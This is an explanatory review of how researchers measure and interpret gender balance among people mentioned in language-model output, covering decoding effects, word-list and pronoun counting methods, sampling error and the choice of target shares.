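# Gender balance among the people mentioned in text generated by language models: measurement and correction

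## What it means for a set of generated texts to be biased

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. People use these models for stories, résumés, lessons and everyday questions, and much of the output mentions people, such as a doctor in a short story, a manager in a sample email or the physicists in a list of notable ones. Researchers who study gender balance count how many of these people are women, men or of no stated gender, then ask whether the proportions are acceptable and how to change them if they are not. A single story about a male engineer is unremarkable, so the count has to cover many texts to reveal a possible bias, such as a thousand stories about engineers with no women among them.

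The simplest experiment is to send a model the same prompt many times. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, give the example of sending "Write a story about a nurse in the UK!" 100 times and counting the nurses by gender. This is an open prompt, which asks for text about a person without stating their gender. The nurses may split evenly, or nearly all may be women. Jiang and colleagues define bias as the difference between the shares in the output and a target distribution, which is the shares somebody has decided the output should have.

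*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) used an open prompt that asked ten models for the opening of a story whose main character has a given occupation. It covered 106 occupations, each in 75 separate sessions per model, for a total of 79,500 stories. Separate sessions matter because, within one conversation, earlier stories become part of the input to later ones and may influence their characters.

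### Where the share comes from

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the prompt and the text so far. A separate routine, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model with a prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could write, and each run is one draw from that distribution.

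Sampling means picking each word at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature adjusts how closely the decoder follows them. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for ordinary models that write from left to right, texts sampled at temperature 1 come exactly from the model's distribution. At any other temperature T, the decoder raises the odds between two words to the power 1/T.

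Suppose a story has reached a point where the next word must be "he" or "she", and the model gives them 60% and 40%. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the temperature does the rest:

| Temperature | Odds of "he" to "she" | Share "he" | Share "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 5.06 to 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 (always the likeliest word) | no limit | 100% | 0% |

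Every row uses the same model. In the last row, which shows greedy decoding, the model's mild preference for one gender leads it to choose that gender every time.

The software that chose which part of a photograph Twitter displayed always picked the part with the highest score, so everyone who uploaded the same picture got the same crop, even if two faces in it scored almost equally. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) named this effect argmax bias, after the mathematical term for the highest-scoring option. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) notes that always taking the top option can amplify the most common class even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

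Lowering the temperature can have little effect on the overall gender balance. Che and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary left-to-right model, write stories about people in various occupations, and treated gender as binary. Moving from temperature 1 to greedy decoding raised the female share only from 0.786 to 0.817. But the overall share can change little even when some occupations become almost entirely female and others almost entirely male. The model's probabilities may also have been so lopsided already that greedy decoding could not amplify them much further.

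Che and colleagues mainly study diffusion language models, a newer kind of model that starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. The default decoder of one such model, LLaDA, randomly draws a word for every blank and keeps the words with the highest probabilities. If it draws the less likely pronoun, it is therefore less likely to keep it. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3, enough to turn a 40% option into a 22% one. Filling the most certain positions first also tended to produce male-leaning context before any pronoun appeared. For stories about a manager, the model gave a woman a 66% probability, but the default decoder made the manager a woman in 21% of stories.

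So the share of women among the people mentioned depends on the model, the prompt and the decoder together, and a published share is hard to interpret without the decoder's settings. Earlier work had found the same dependence for other measures of bias. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) found that changing the decoder's settings could even reverse which group came out better, and recommended that researchers report them.

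Training also matters. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training on example answers and on human or automated preferences. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked the assistant GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, giving one answer per call. Over 200 calls at temperature 1, it answered A 100% of the time.

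OLMo 2's developers released the model at each stage of its training, so the gap between requested and produced shares can be compared across stages. The gap is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The gap was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after the three successive post-training stages.

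The sampling in these tests worked correctly, but the probabilities were concentrated on one answer, in some cases with odds of more than a million to one over the runner-up. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering a 70/30 split from such odds would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2. The experiments used letters and numbers and asked for a stated mix, so they don't measure gender in stories, but they show that temperature 1 doesn't guarantee variety.

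### Pointwise and distributional bias

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, draws the distinction that organises this field, between pointwise and distributional stereotyping. Pointwise stereotyping is visible in a single output. Distributional stereotyping is the repetition of "a seemingly harmless association of certain properties with a group", which only an analysis of many outputs reveals.

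In the passage's first example, a model uses passive verbs more often with female names than with male ones. This concerns portrayal, or how texts describe people, which has to be measured separately. In the second, a system writes fantasy stories whose villains are always male. The fault is the absence of female villains across the stories, since a male villain is fine in any one story and no sentence needs correcting. Weidinger and colleagues offer the villains as an illustration and report no count. Elsewhere they suggest that always choosing the most likely word may be one technical reason why models exclude people outside the norm.

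Weidinger and colleagues credit the distinction to Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), who wanted to control what a model writes. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, they observed that most existing methods took a "pointwise" view and judged each output by itself. Such methods cannot enforce a condition on the whole set of outputs. If every story with a female engineer earns the same reward, maximising reward does nothing to keep the share of such stories at half. Khalifa and colleagues designed their training method to address that problem. Weidinger and colleagues adopted the vocabulary, but used it to describe faults in a model's output rather than requirements on the model.

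Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, restated the idea by distinguishing instance harm from distributional harm. A slur is an instance harm because it is harmful by itself. If a model refers to doctors as male more often than as any other gender when the context leaves gender open, that "could constitute a distributional harm", even though the phrase "he was a doctor" is harmless by itself. For slurs, it makes sense to measure how many there are and try to reduce that number, whereas measuring a distributional harm usually requires a comparison between groups.

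A test can mislead if it confuses bias across a set of texts with harm in a single text. Rauh and colleagues give the example of StereoSet, which compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of its opposite. A model equally likely to produce either sentence would do well on such a test, but some of the stereotypes should not appear at all, however probable the alternative is.

Discussions of bias also slide into discussions of harm. A skew can be counted, but calling it harmful is a further claim about its effect on people. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish allocational harm, the unfair division of resources and opportunities, from representational harm, which includes stereotyping, misrepresenting and demeaning a group. A program that analyses CVs and recommends fewer women to recruiters does allocational harm. A run of stories with only male engineers does not deny anyone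 a job, so any harm it does is representational. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines representational harms as the real-world effects of what a system does, so under that definition counting texts is not enough to establish one.

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, describe three approaches to representational harm in the research: looking for unequal rates in the aggregate, objectionable individual outputs, and absent groups. They see the first as borrowed from the study of how systems distribute goods. The missing female villains fit both the first and third approaches, because noticing their absence requires a count. The definition of distributional bias does not specify which shares would be fair.

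### The share as an expected value

Khalifa and colleagues also supply the exact definition. Let φ(x) be a feature of a text x that equals 1 if the text mentions a female character and 0 if it does not. Let p(x) be the probability that the model, with a given prompt and decoder, produces x. The quantity of interest is the expected value of the feature:

μ = Σ p(x) φ(x), summed over all possible texts x.

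The quantity μ is the probability that the next text will mention a woman, or equivalently the share of such texts in an endless series of runs. Distributional bias is the gap between μ and its target.

In the same formula, the two kinds of requirement set different expected values. In the example from Khalifa and colleagues, every text must be about sports, so the sports feature needs an expected value of 1.0. Because the feature is always 0 or 1, it can average 1.0 only if every text has it, so this is a pointwise constraint. The target for female characters is 0.5, so any single text may have the feature or lack it.

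Researchers can't observe μ directly, so they estimate it by running the prompt repeatedly and averaging the results. If a model is exactly at parity, the target that gives each gender an equal share, 100 runs will yield between 40 and 60 women about 19 times in 20, so a count of 57 women would not by itself show that the model is biased.

The choice of feature also affects the measured bias. A text with no stated gender scores 0 and stays in the denominator. If, out of 100 stories, 30 are about a woman, 30 are about a man and 40 are about someone whose gender is never given, the share of women is 30% of all stories but 50% of those that state a gender. A story with both a woman and a man scores 1, so a model could meet the 0.5 target while mentioning a man in every story. A feature based only on the main character avoids this problem but leaves out everyone else in the story.

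The measured balance also depends on which prompts are averaged together. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a nurse, always identified as a woman, and 100 about an engineer, always identified as a man. The overall share of women is 50%, even though each prompt produces only one gender.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark, measures two kinds of bias separately. Demographic representation compares overall mentions of each group with an equal split. Stereotypical association makes the same comparison for one concept at a time, such as "mathematician". Both use total variation distance, which for two genders and an equal target ranges from 0 (equal mentions) to 0.5 (only one gender mentioned). Texts that mention women and men equally often, but in which all the nurses are women and all the engineers are men, would score 0 on demographic representation and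 0.5 on stereotypical association for each occupation.

The overall share of women is an average of the shares for each prompt, weighted by how often each prompt was run. Suppose a model mentions only men in stories about engineers and only women in stories about nurses. The overall share is 50% women if the two prompts are run equally often, but 25% if there are three engineer stories for every nurse story. The result depends on the tester's list of occupations as much as on the model. The total is always balanced when every prompt is balanced, but it can also be balanced when the prompts are not, as in the 50% case. Reporting only the overall share leaves out the differences between prompts, which are most of what a reader would want to know.

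Even the gender balance measured for a single occupation, such as engineers, can depend on small changes in wording. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, reports that changing "was" to "is" in a template about gender and occupation altered the observed trends.

### Hard cases

One story with a male villain is not biased by the definition, because a single 0 is compatible with any μ below 1, and a model at parity produces a male villain half the time. A run of male villains is more suspicious. If every villain is a man or a woman, a model at parity produces five men in a row about 3% of the time and ten in a row about 0.1% of the time. A single story could still be biased pointwise, for instance if the narrator declares that women lack the nerve for villainy.

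Some researchers would infer more from a single text. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as giving someone or something less emphasis than a better alternative text would have given. Such a claim is easiest to support when the output has to reflect a source. For example, a meeting summary that omits one employee's contribution can be compared with the meeting. An open prompt doesn't specify who should appear. One could still propose an alternative, such as the same story with a female villain, but under this definition it is better only because it does less to reproduce some undesirable social, historical or past pattern, so the judgment still depends on many texts.

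The definition also applies to a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt. All the probability is on one text, so with a single main character μ is either 0 or 1, and the gap from parity is 0.5, the largest possible. That text is still not biased by itself, and it takes a second run to discover the repetition. Such a model cannot reach parity on any one prompt with a single main character, but it can balance one prompt against another.

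Real models come close to this. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that leading models, given little direction, write stories from a narrow range of names, places and occupations, and that a lighthouse keeper called Elias is a recurring character. Training data does not easily explain the pattern. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data of the open model OLMo 3, only 3.8% contained any of the 11 unusual words that mark such stories.

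Repetition and gender skew are separate faults. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) traced recurring names across published web pages and e-books. In one e-book series, the recurring protagonists are Dr. Elena Vasquez and Professor Marcus Chen. Judging by the names, they are a woman and a man, so the protagonists are balanced by gender even though they never vary.

The remaining case is a user who asks for only one story. If the nurse in it is a woman, this user has no grounds for complaint, since the other draws went to other people. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, makes this point about biases linked to users' names, which could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even though no single user detects them. *Image Cropping on Twitter* goes further and suggests, as a theory that user studies could test, that people who never see the other possible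 outputs may take the one they get for fact. The claim of harm depends on something like this theory, but the definition of distributional bias does not, because μ is the same whether or not anyone notices.

### What the notion leaves out

A slur is a pointwise fault, meaning that a single output is enough to establish it. The right number of slurs is zero, so dividing them equally between women and men would not fix the problem.

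Unequal treatment of users is closer to distributional bias in the sense used here, because it also takes many outputs to detect, but it concerns the people who write the prompts rather than the people who appear in the text. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness toward the user "first-person fairness". They sent the same request under different user names and compared the replies, looking for cases such as a chatbot that advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of reply pairs for random English prompts. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story had the highest rates, above 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

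The study mentions stories in which the main character's gender matches the user's. If half the users are women, a chatbot that writes such stories produces a balanced total, but each user reads only about main characters of their own gender. If the user's name is treated as part of the prompt, this is the same problem as in the case of the nurses and engineers.

Errors in resolving pronouns are a separate matter. In tests such as Winogender, a model reads a sentence with two people and a pronoun and must identify whom the pronoun refers to. Each question has a right answer, unlike an open prompt. Rauh and colleagues classify these tests as measures of capability fairness, meaning equal or justifiably different performance across groups, and separate them from tests of representational harm. Gopher did considerably worse on Winogender when the right answer went against the occupational stereotype,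 as judged by official US figures for the share of women in each occupation. Larger models were more accurate on both those sentences and the others, but the separate measure of gender and occupation bias in *Scaling Language Models* showed no clear trend with size.

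## How the gender of the people mentioned is counted

Most studies of gender balance follow the same steps. Researchers choose open-ended prompts, run each one many times, decide whom each text is about, assign that person a gender, compute each gender's share and estimate how much the shares could vary by chance. Each step involves a choice, and some of these choices affect the result more than switching models does.

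In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) took 60 occupations from the Winogender test and added software engineer, cook and pilot. For each occupation, one prompt asked for a persona and another for a description written like a biography, and neither stated a gender. They ran each prompt 100 times on each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. This produced 12,600 texts per model, so they wrote a short program to assign the genders.

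### Finding the right person

Counting pronouns is a more reliable way to identify the main person's gender in a biography than in a story, because most pronouns in a biography refer to its subject. In a story about a nurse called Maria looking after a talkative male patient, "he" may outnumber "she", and a program that goes by the more common pronoun will then record Maria as a man.

Coreference resolution is meant to keep pronouns from being counted toward the wrong person. A program links each pronoun to the person it refers to, and the researcher then infers a nurse's gender, for example, only from the pronouns linked to the nurse. But some sentences are ambiguous. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was running late", "she" could be either person. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024) cites earlier tests in which coreference programs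 tended to follow occupational stereotypes. Such a program would tend to link "she" to the nurse, so the count would miss some female doctors.

Döll and colleagues avoided the problem of matching pronouns to occupations by writing 20 test sentences that each contain exactly one of each. But these sentences are much simpler than the stories people ask language models to write.

### Word lists and gender polarity

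The simplest way to assign a gender is to count gendered words. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) had language models of the time continue the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". Their list has nine words for each gender: he, him, his, himself, he's, man, men, boy and boys, and the female equivalents. They count a text as male if it has more male words than female, and as neutral if it has neither.

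A list this short misses words such as "father" and "actress". Dhamala and colleagues therefore added two scores that use every word in the text. They relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the company it keeps, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "he" from those for "she" gives a direction, and each word gets a score b between −1 (male) and 1 (female) for how closely it points that way. Most words score near zero, so a plain average would make almost every text look neutral. One of the two scores, Gender-Wavg, gives strongly gendered words more weight:

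Gender-Wavg = Σ sgn(bᵢ) bᵢ² / Σ |bᵢ|

Here sgn(bᵢ) is the sign of the word's score. For four words that score 0.6, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the plain average is 0.15, but Gender-Wavg is 0.36/0.8 = 0.45. The other score, Gender-Max, is the score of the most gendered word, in this case 0.6. With either score, a text counts as female at 0.25 or above and as male at −0.25 or below.

To check these methods, Dhamala and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,020 texts, with at least three workers per text. Gender-Max matched the workers' labels for 91% of the texts, Gender-Wavg for 89% and the word list for 85%. The word list's most common error was labeling a text neutral when the workers had labeled it male.

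The choice of method could reverse a result even though those figures look close. BERT, one of the models, continued 3,009 prompts about arts and entertainment. The word list classified 104 of its texts as male and 68 as female, while Gender-Max classified 133 as male and 153 as female.

The embedding scores also mix up the gender of the people mentioned with how people are portrayed, which this field tries to measure separately. An adjective that writers mostly use for women can shift a text's score towards female even if the text mentions no woman. Dhamala and colleagues reduced one form of this problem by using embeddings from which other researchers had removed the gender associations of occupations.

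The prompts were a further weakness. The methods classified only 6.57% of all the profession texts as male or female, because prompts such as "A flight nurse is a registered" tend to lead to definitions rather than descriptions of a person. Among the 1,173 original Wikipedia sentences about healthcare, the word list classified 3 as male and 19 as female, so any gender ratio for them is based on 22 sentences.

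### Pronouns and titles

Mickel and colleagues' program also counts words, but it adds titles, allows for non-binary people and discards texts it cannot place. It makes three counts:

- **Female:** she, her, hers, herself, female, Mrs. and Ms.
- **Male:** he, him, his, himself, male and Mr.
- **Neutral:** they and their.

It also checks for a non-binary term, meaning "nonbinary", "non-binary" or "they/them". It then applies these rules in order:

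1. If the text has a non-binary term and the neutral count exceeds the female and male counts together, the person is non-binary.
2. If the male count exceeds the female and neutral counts together, the person is male. If there is no non-binary term, it is enough for the male count to exceed the female count.
3. The same test with female and male exchanged makes the person female.
4. The program discards every other text.

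This is the version in the paper's pseudocode. The description in the main text leaves out the words "female" and "male" and compares each count with the other two separately.

The program uses the neutral count only when a text contains a non-binary term. This is sensible, because "they" in a doctor's biography usually refers to the patients. But suppose a female doctor's biography mentions her non-binary patients and contains 12 female words, 3 male ones and 10 neutral ones. The program discards the text because it has fewer female words than male and neutral words combined, although any reader would immediately recognize that the doctor is a woman.

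Mickel and colleagues tested the rule on texts whose prompts had specified a gender. It was right for 99.92% of the texts about women, 99.85% of those about men and 99.67% of those about non-binary people. Outright errors stayed below 0.01%, or about 3 in 37,800 texts for women. The program had discarded nearly all the remaining texts.

This was an easy test because a model told to describe a woman will usually make her gender plain. The program discarded at most 0.33% of these texts for any gender, but with the open prompts it discarded 19.5% of the texts from GPT-3.5, 5.7% from GPT-4o-mini and 1.8% from Llama 3.1. The validation therefore shows that the program rarely mistakes a woman for a man, but it provides little evidence of how well the program handles texts where gender is hard to identify.

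The published shares exclude discarded texts, so they describe about 80% of GPT-3.5's texts but nearly all of Llama 3.1's. The two models' shares are therefore not quite comparable.

### First names

A name can indicate gender when a text has no pronouns. For each of 45 jobs, Döll and colleagues asked four models ten times for ten possible first names for a person in that job. They looked the names up in American records and treated a name as unisex if less than 95% of the people with that name share one gender. They then counted half of the unisex names as female and half as male.

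That last step pulls every result towards 50%. In one model's output, 23.1% of the names were unisex. For an occupation with that proportion of unisex names, the measured share of women could be at most about 88% (76.9% plus half of 23.1%), even if all the other names were female.

The gender associated with a name also depends on the country. Döll and colleagues note that Andrea is typically a man in Italy and a woman in many other places, and that Yuri is a man's name in Russia but usually a woman's in Japan. Using American records will give the wrong gender for both names in a story set in Rome or Moscow. The gender associated with a name can also change over time, often from male to unisex or female, so the same list of names can give different shares of men and women depending on which decade's records are used.

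### A second model as judge

Researchers can also have another language model read each text and report the main character's gender. This second model can use clues that a word list lacks, such as "her husband" or "a father of two", and can ignore other characters, such as a talkative patient. Mickel and colleagues preferred their rule because people can see why it gave a particular answer. The second model could also share the stereotypes of the model under test. If it labels a nurse of unstated gender as a woman, the measured share of women will be too high.

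Whichever method a study uses, the best check is to compare its results with human labels on a sample of the study's own texts. People seem to find labelling gender fairly easy. In *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labelled the same 200 texts and agreed completely on gender. A study's sample has to include texts that the automatic method discards, since those are where it is most likely to miss people.

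### Counting texts, people or words

Suppose a model writes ten stories. Nine are about a woman and use two female words each, and the tenth is about a man and uses thirty male words. Women are the subject of 90% of the stories, but only 18 of the 48 gendered words, or 37.5%, are female. Both figures are correct, so the model can look heavily skewed towards women or skewed towards men, depending on whether stories or words are counted.

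Counting by text measures how often a woman is the subject. Counting by word comes closer to measuring how much of the writing concerns women, but long texts and writers who prefer pronouns to names dominate the count. A study could also count people. If a story's main character is a female engineer with three male colleagues, the story is 100% female by main character and 25% female by person.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) counts the male and female words in everything a model has generated. Its demographic representation score is the total variation distance between their shares and parity or another target.

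If 62% of the gendered words are male and 38% are female, the distance from an even split is ½ (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12. With two genders, this distance always equals the gap between the female share and 50%. It would also be 0.12 if 62% of the words were female, so a reader needs the share itself to know which gender the model mentions more often.

HELM illustrates the score with four short sentences that contain five male words and two female ones, which gives a distance of 0.214. Three of the sentences are about mathematicians: two men, with three male words between them, and one woman, with one female word. A third of the mathematicians are therefore women, but only a quarter of the gendered words near "mathematician" are female, and the word-based score for that occupation uses the quarter. The fourth sentence is about a father, a son and a daughter playing soccer, and its three gendered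 words also count towards the overall score.

The benchmark computes the score on all its main text-generation tasks, including summarizing news articles. A faithful summary of an article about a man will contain "he", so the result on such tasks depends on the articles as well as the model, a problem that open prompts avoid.

HELM's developers warn that such counts can be brittle, in particular because writers tend to mention a gender when they find it unexpected. "Male nurse" and "female nurse" are therefore not equally common, and a word count for nurses can include more male words partly because male nurses seem unusual. *CLEVA* (2023) still adopted the score for testing models in Chinese, and *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for measuring fairness, includes it.

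Researchers often summarise results for many occupations with the mean absolute error, the average gap between the share of women a model produces and the target share. Suppose a model's texts all state a gender, and women make up 90% of its nurses, 50% of its bartenders and 20% of its engineers. If the target is parity, the gaps are 40, 0 and 30 points. The mean absolute error is therefore 23.3 points, even though the average share of women, 53.3%, looks nearly balanced.

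### How much of the result is chance

If a model's true share of women is p and a researcher collects n independent texts, the standard error is the typical distance between the observed share and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 texts and a true share of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The observed share falls within two standard errors of the true share about 19 times in 20, which gives the range of 40 to 60 women in 100 texts at parity. Halving the standard error requires four times as many texts.

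| Texts per occupation | Standard error at a 50% share | Standard error at a 90% share |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 27,800 | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

The first row is the number of stories per occupation and model in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. The third row is the corresponding number in Mickel and colleagues' study before any stories were discarded.

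Mickel and colleagues report standard errors below 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, for every occupation and conclude that their percentages are reliable to the nearest point. With an even gender split, a standard error that small would require about 27,800 texts per occupation, but they had at most 200.

The published standard errors seem to be the standard deviation divided by 200, the number of texts, when the formula requires dividing by the square root of that number. For GPT-3.5's mechanics, the table of errors gives 0.00035355. If one text out of 200 differs in gender from all the others, the standard deviation is 0.0707, and dividing that by 200 gives the published figure. Dividing it by √200 gives the correct standard error, 0.005.

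So the true errors are about 14 times as large as the published ones. For an occupation near an even split, the standard error is at least 3.5 points, and the 95% margin is about 7 points either way. Mickel and colleagues sort occupations into bands ten points wide, so an occupation near the edge of a band could easily belong in the next one. Their averages across all occupations are much more precise, because each is based on at least 10,000 texts and has a sampling error of half a point or less.

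The table of errors also gives zero for nurses in all three models, because every nurse the program could classify had the same gender. The formula doesn't work in this case, since 200 identical results don't prove that the model always gives that result. A model that made 1.5% of its nurses men would still produce 200 women in a row about one time in 20.

All of this assumes independent texts, which repeated runs don't always provide. Döll and colleagues ran each of their 20 sentences five times per occupation, for 100 results, but set the temperature almost to zero. At that setting, the five runs are nearly identical, apart from any effect of the order in which the prompt listed the pronouns. The effective sample size may be closer to 20 than 100, which would make the standard error about 11 percentage points at an even split.

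Their lists of names have the opposite problem. The sample reply for a cashier lists Emily, John, Sarah, Michael, Jessica, Carlos, Aisha, David, Linda and Samuel, alternating between women and men. Ten names from one reply are not independent draws, so a model that balances its lists this way might still make every cashier a woman if it had to name one at a time.

Chance also inflates the mean absolute error, because positive and negative deviations don't cancel as they do in an average share. With 100 texts per occupation, a model at exact parity for every occupation would still show a mean absolute error of about 4 points, however many occupations the study covered. A result of 5 points in such a study is therefore close to the best that any model could achieve.

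### How the question changes the answer

Researchers who have access to a model's probabilities can avoid sampling error. They stop the text just before a pronoun and read off the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". These values are exact, but they apply only to that point in that text, and the earlier words may already have determined the pronoun.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, used this method and also counted the pronouns that models generated. They tested six open models on people with a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache. In one task, the plain prompt was "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by the attribute. A second version replaced "the word" with "the gendered pronoun", and two more rephrased both prompts as direct questions, as in a typical test.

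The total variation distance between the shares of "he", "she" and "they" measured how much the versions differed. It averaged about 0.5 for most models, equivalent to a shift from 75% "he" and 25% "they" to the reverse. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, as its pronouns changed little when gender was mentioned.

When the prompt looked more like a test of gender bias, models consistently used "they" more and "he" less, while the change in "she" varied from model to model. Models do not seem to have taken the request for a gendered pronoun literally, because that should have made "they", the least gendered of the three, less common. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models have learned from their training data how people write when bias is the topic, and see no need to assume that a model knows it is being tested.

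They also reworded the prompts of two published bias tests to make gender more prominent. The scores shifted significantly, and some reversed. Counting generated pronouns tended to exaggerate the shifts compared with reading probabilities, because a small change in probability can flip the generated pronoun. They advise using many differently worded prompts, reporting how much results vary between them, and avoiding heavy instructions unless the study is about them. The story requests in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* at least resemble something users ask for.

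The results of Döll and colleagues show how large the effect of the task can be. They gave the same four models four different tasks about the same 45 jobs and fitted a line relating the share of women in each job's output to the share in the US workforce. The table gives the value of each line for a job that is half female in reality:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
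| Choose the likelier of two full sentences, one with "he" and one with "she" | 77% | 85% | 76% | 70% |
| Supply the next word, a pronoun | 25% | 40% | 43% | 35% |
| Fill in a missing pronoun | 20% | 38% | 40% | 29% |
| List ten first names | 46% | 37% | 43% | 46% |

The three pronoun tasks offered only male and female options, so the denominator leaves out no neutral answers. The last row splits unisex names evenly between male and female. GPT-4's results vary by 57 points between tasks, while the largest difference between models on any one task is 20 points. Döll and colleagues likewise conclude that the method matters more than the model. A claim like "GPT-4o favours women" therefore means little unless the task is specified, and two studies that disagree about a model may have given it different tasks.

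### Non-binary people

Most of these methods cannot record a non-binary person. HELM and BOLD count only two genders, and Döll and colleagues told their models to choose a male or female pronoun so that "they" would not appear.

Adding "they" to the word list would not solve this, because "they" can refer to several people, to one person whose gender the writer leaves open, or to a non-binary person. To separate these uses, Mickel and colleagues count a character as non-binary only if the text includes an explicit term such as "non-binary". If a story calls an engineer "they" throughout without such a term, their program either discards the story or assigns the engineer the gender of a relative whom the story calls "he" or "she".

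Gao and Kreiss checked whether models that used a singular "they" went on to state the person's gender, as in "They are a woman." Only 1.5% of the continuations did. The models were mostly leaving gender out, so the person was not clearly a woman or a man, but was not necessarily non-binary either. A count needs separate categories for unstated gender and for non-binary people, although the pronoun alone is often not enough to distinguish them.

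### Languages with gendered nouns

In English, a prompt can easily name an occupation and leave the person's gender open, because words like "lawyer" and "nurse" have no gender. In Italian, a lawyer is an *avvocato* if male and an *avvocata* if female, so naming the occupation suggests the person's gender. Casula and colleagues also used a neutral form, *avvocat\**, in which an asterisk replaces the ending. Some nouns, such as *agente* (agent), are the same for both genders in the singular, but in the plural the article indicates the gender.

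English word lists do not work for Italian, which often drops the subject pronoun and whose words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned rather than with the owner. Researchers then have to infer the person's gender from the endings of nouns and adjectives, but a masculine ending may be only the grammatical default.

Casula and colleagues tested how nine models respond when the prompt states a gender. The models continued sentences about people in hundreds of occupations, with masculine, feminine and neutral wording, and annotators read 4,500 of the continuations. The continuation changed the person's gender in 0.33% of the English texts and 36.6% of the Italian ones. None of the changes followed a masculine prompt, and most were to masculine. A third of the texts came from masculine prompts, so the models changed the gender in roughly 55% of the Italian texts with feminine or neutral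 prompts.

If Italian texts switch to masculine forms even after the prompt has named a woman, then a masculine ending is weak evidence that a character is a man when the prompt leaves gender open. A low share of women in Italian texts could reflect whom the model writes about, the grammatical forms it uses, or both, and counting endings cannot separate these causes.

The count misses some people because the models sometimes treated a job title as something other than a person, as when a "mixed crop and animal producer" became a farm. In Italian, they treated the title as an organisation or other abstract entity in 12.3% of the texts with feminine prompts, 10.6% of those with neutral prompts and 1.9% of those with masculine prompts. Casula and colleagues link this partly to Italian word endings used for both workers and tools, especially in the feminine.

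Even the human labels depend on conventions. The annotators counted "she aspires to be a foreman" as a change of gender because the feminine word is "forewoman". An annotator who read "foreman" as gender-neutral would have found fewer errors in the same English texts.

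## What the counted share is compared with

Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about software developers, states a gender in each and makes 40% of the developers women. Women are about 21% of software developers in US labour statistics, so the stories' share is 19 percentage points too high if the target is the workforce and 10 points too low if the target is parity. More careful counting won't settle which target to use, because both comparisons start from the same count.

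When the share is between 21% and 50%, moving it closer to one target moves it the same distance away from the other. Outside that range, it has to move in the same direction to approach either target. If only 5% of the fictional developers are women, for example, the share is below both targets, so a company can start raising it before choosing a target.

The target can change which model looks better. Jiang and colleagues scored the same models against both labour statistics and parity, counting only women and men. For US occupations, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a mean absolute error of 13.0 points from labour statistics, much lower than the 30.5 points for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Measured from parity, Qwen's error was slightly higher than Llama's, at 30.6 points compared with 26.9.

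In the lists of first names that Döll and colleagues collected, the share of women differs too little between jobs to match the workforce and too much for parity. Their fitted line for GPT-4 gives 29% women for a job whose US workforce is 10% women, and 62% for a job whose workforce is 90% women.

### Five possible targets

**Parity** gives women and men equal shares whenever the prompt leaves gender open. The strongest argument for it is that neither gender becomes the default for any role. It also needs no data and works for fictional roles such as wizards as well as for real occupations, which may be why HELM's representation score uses an equal split. Equal shares for women, men and non-binary people, however, would make a third of all characters non-binary, far above their share of any population. Most studies avoid this problem by applying parity to women and men only.

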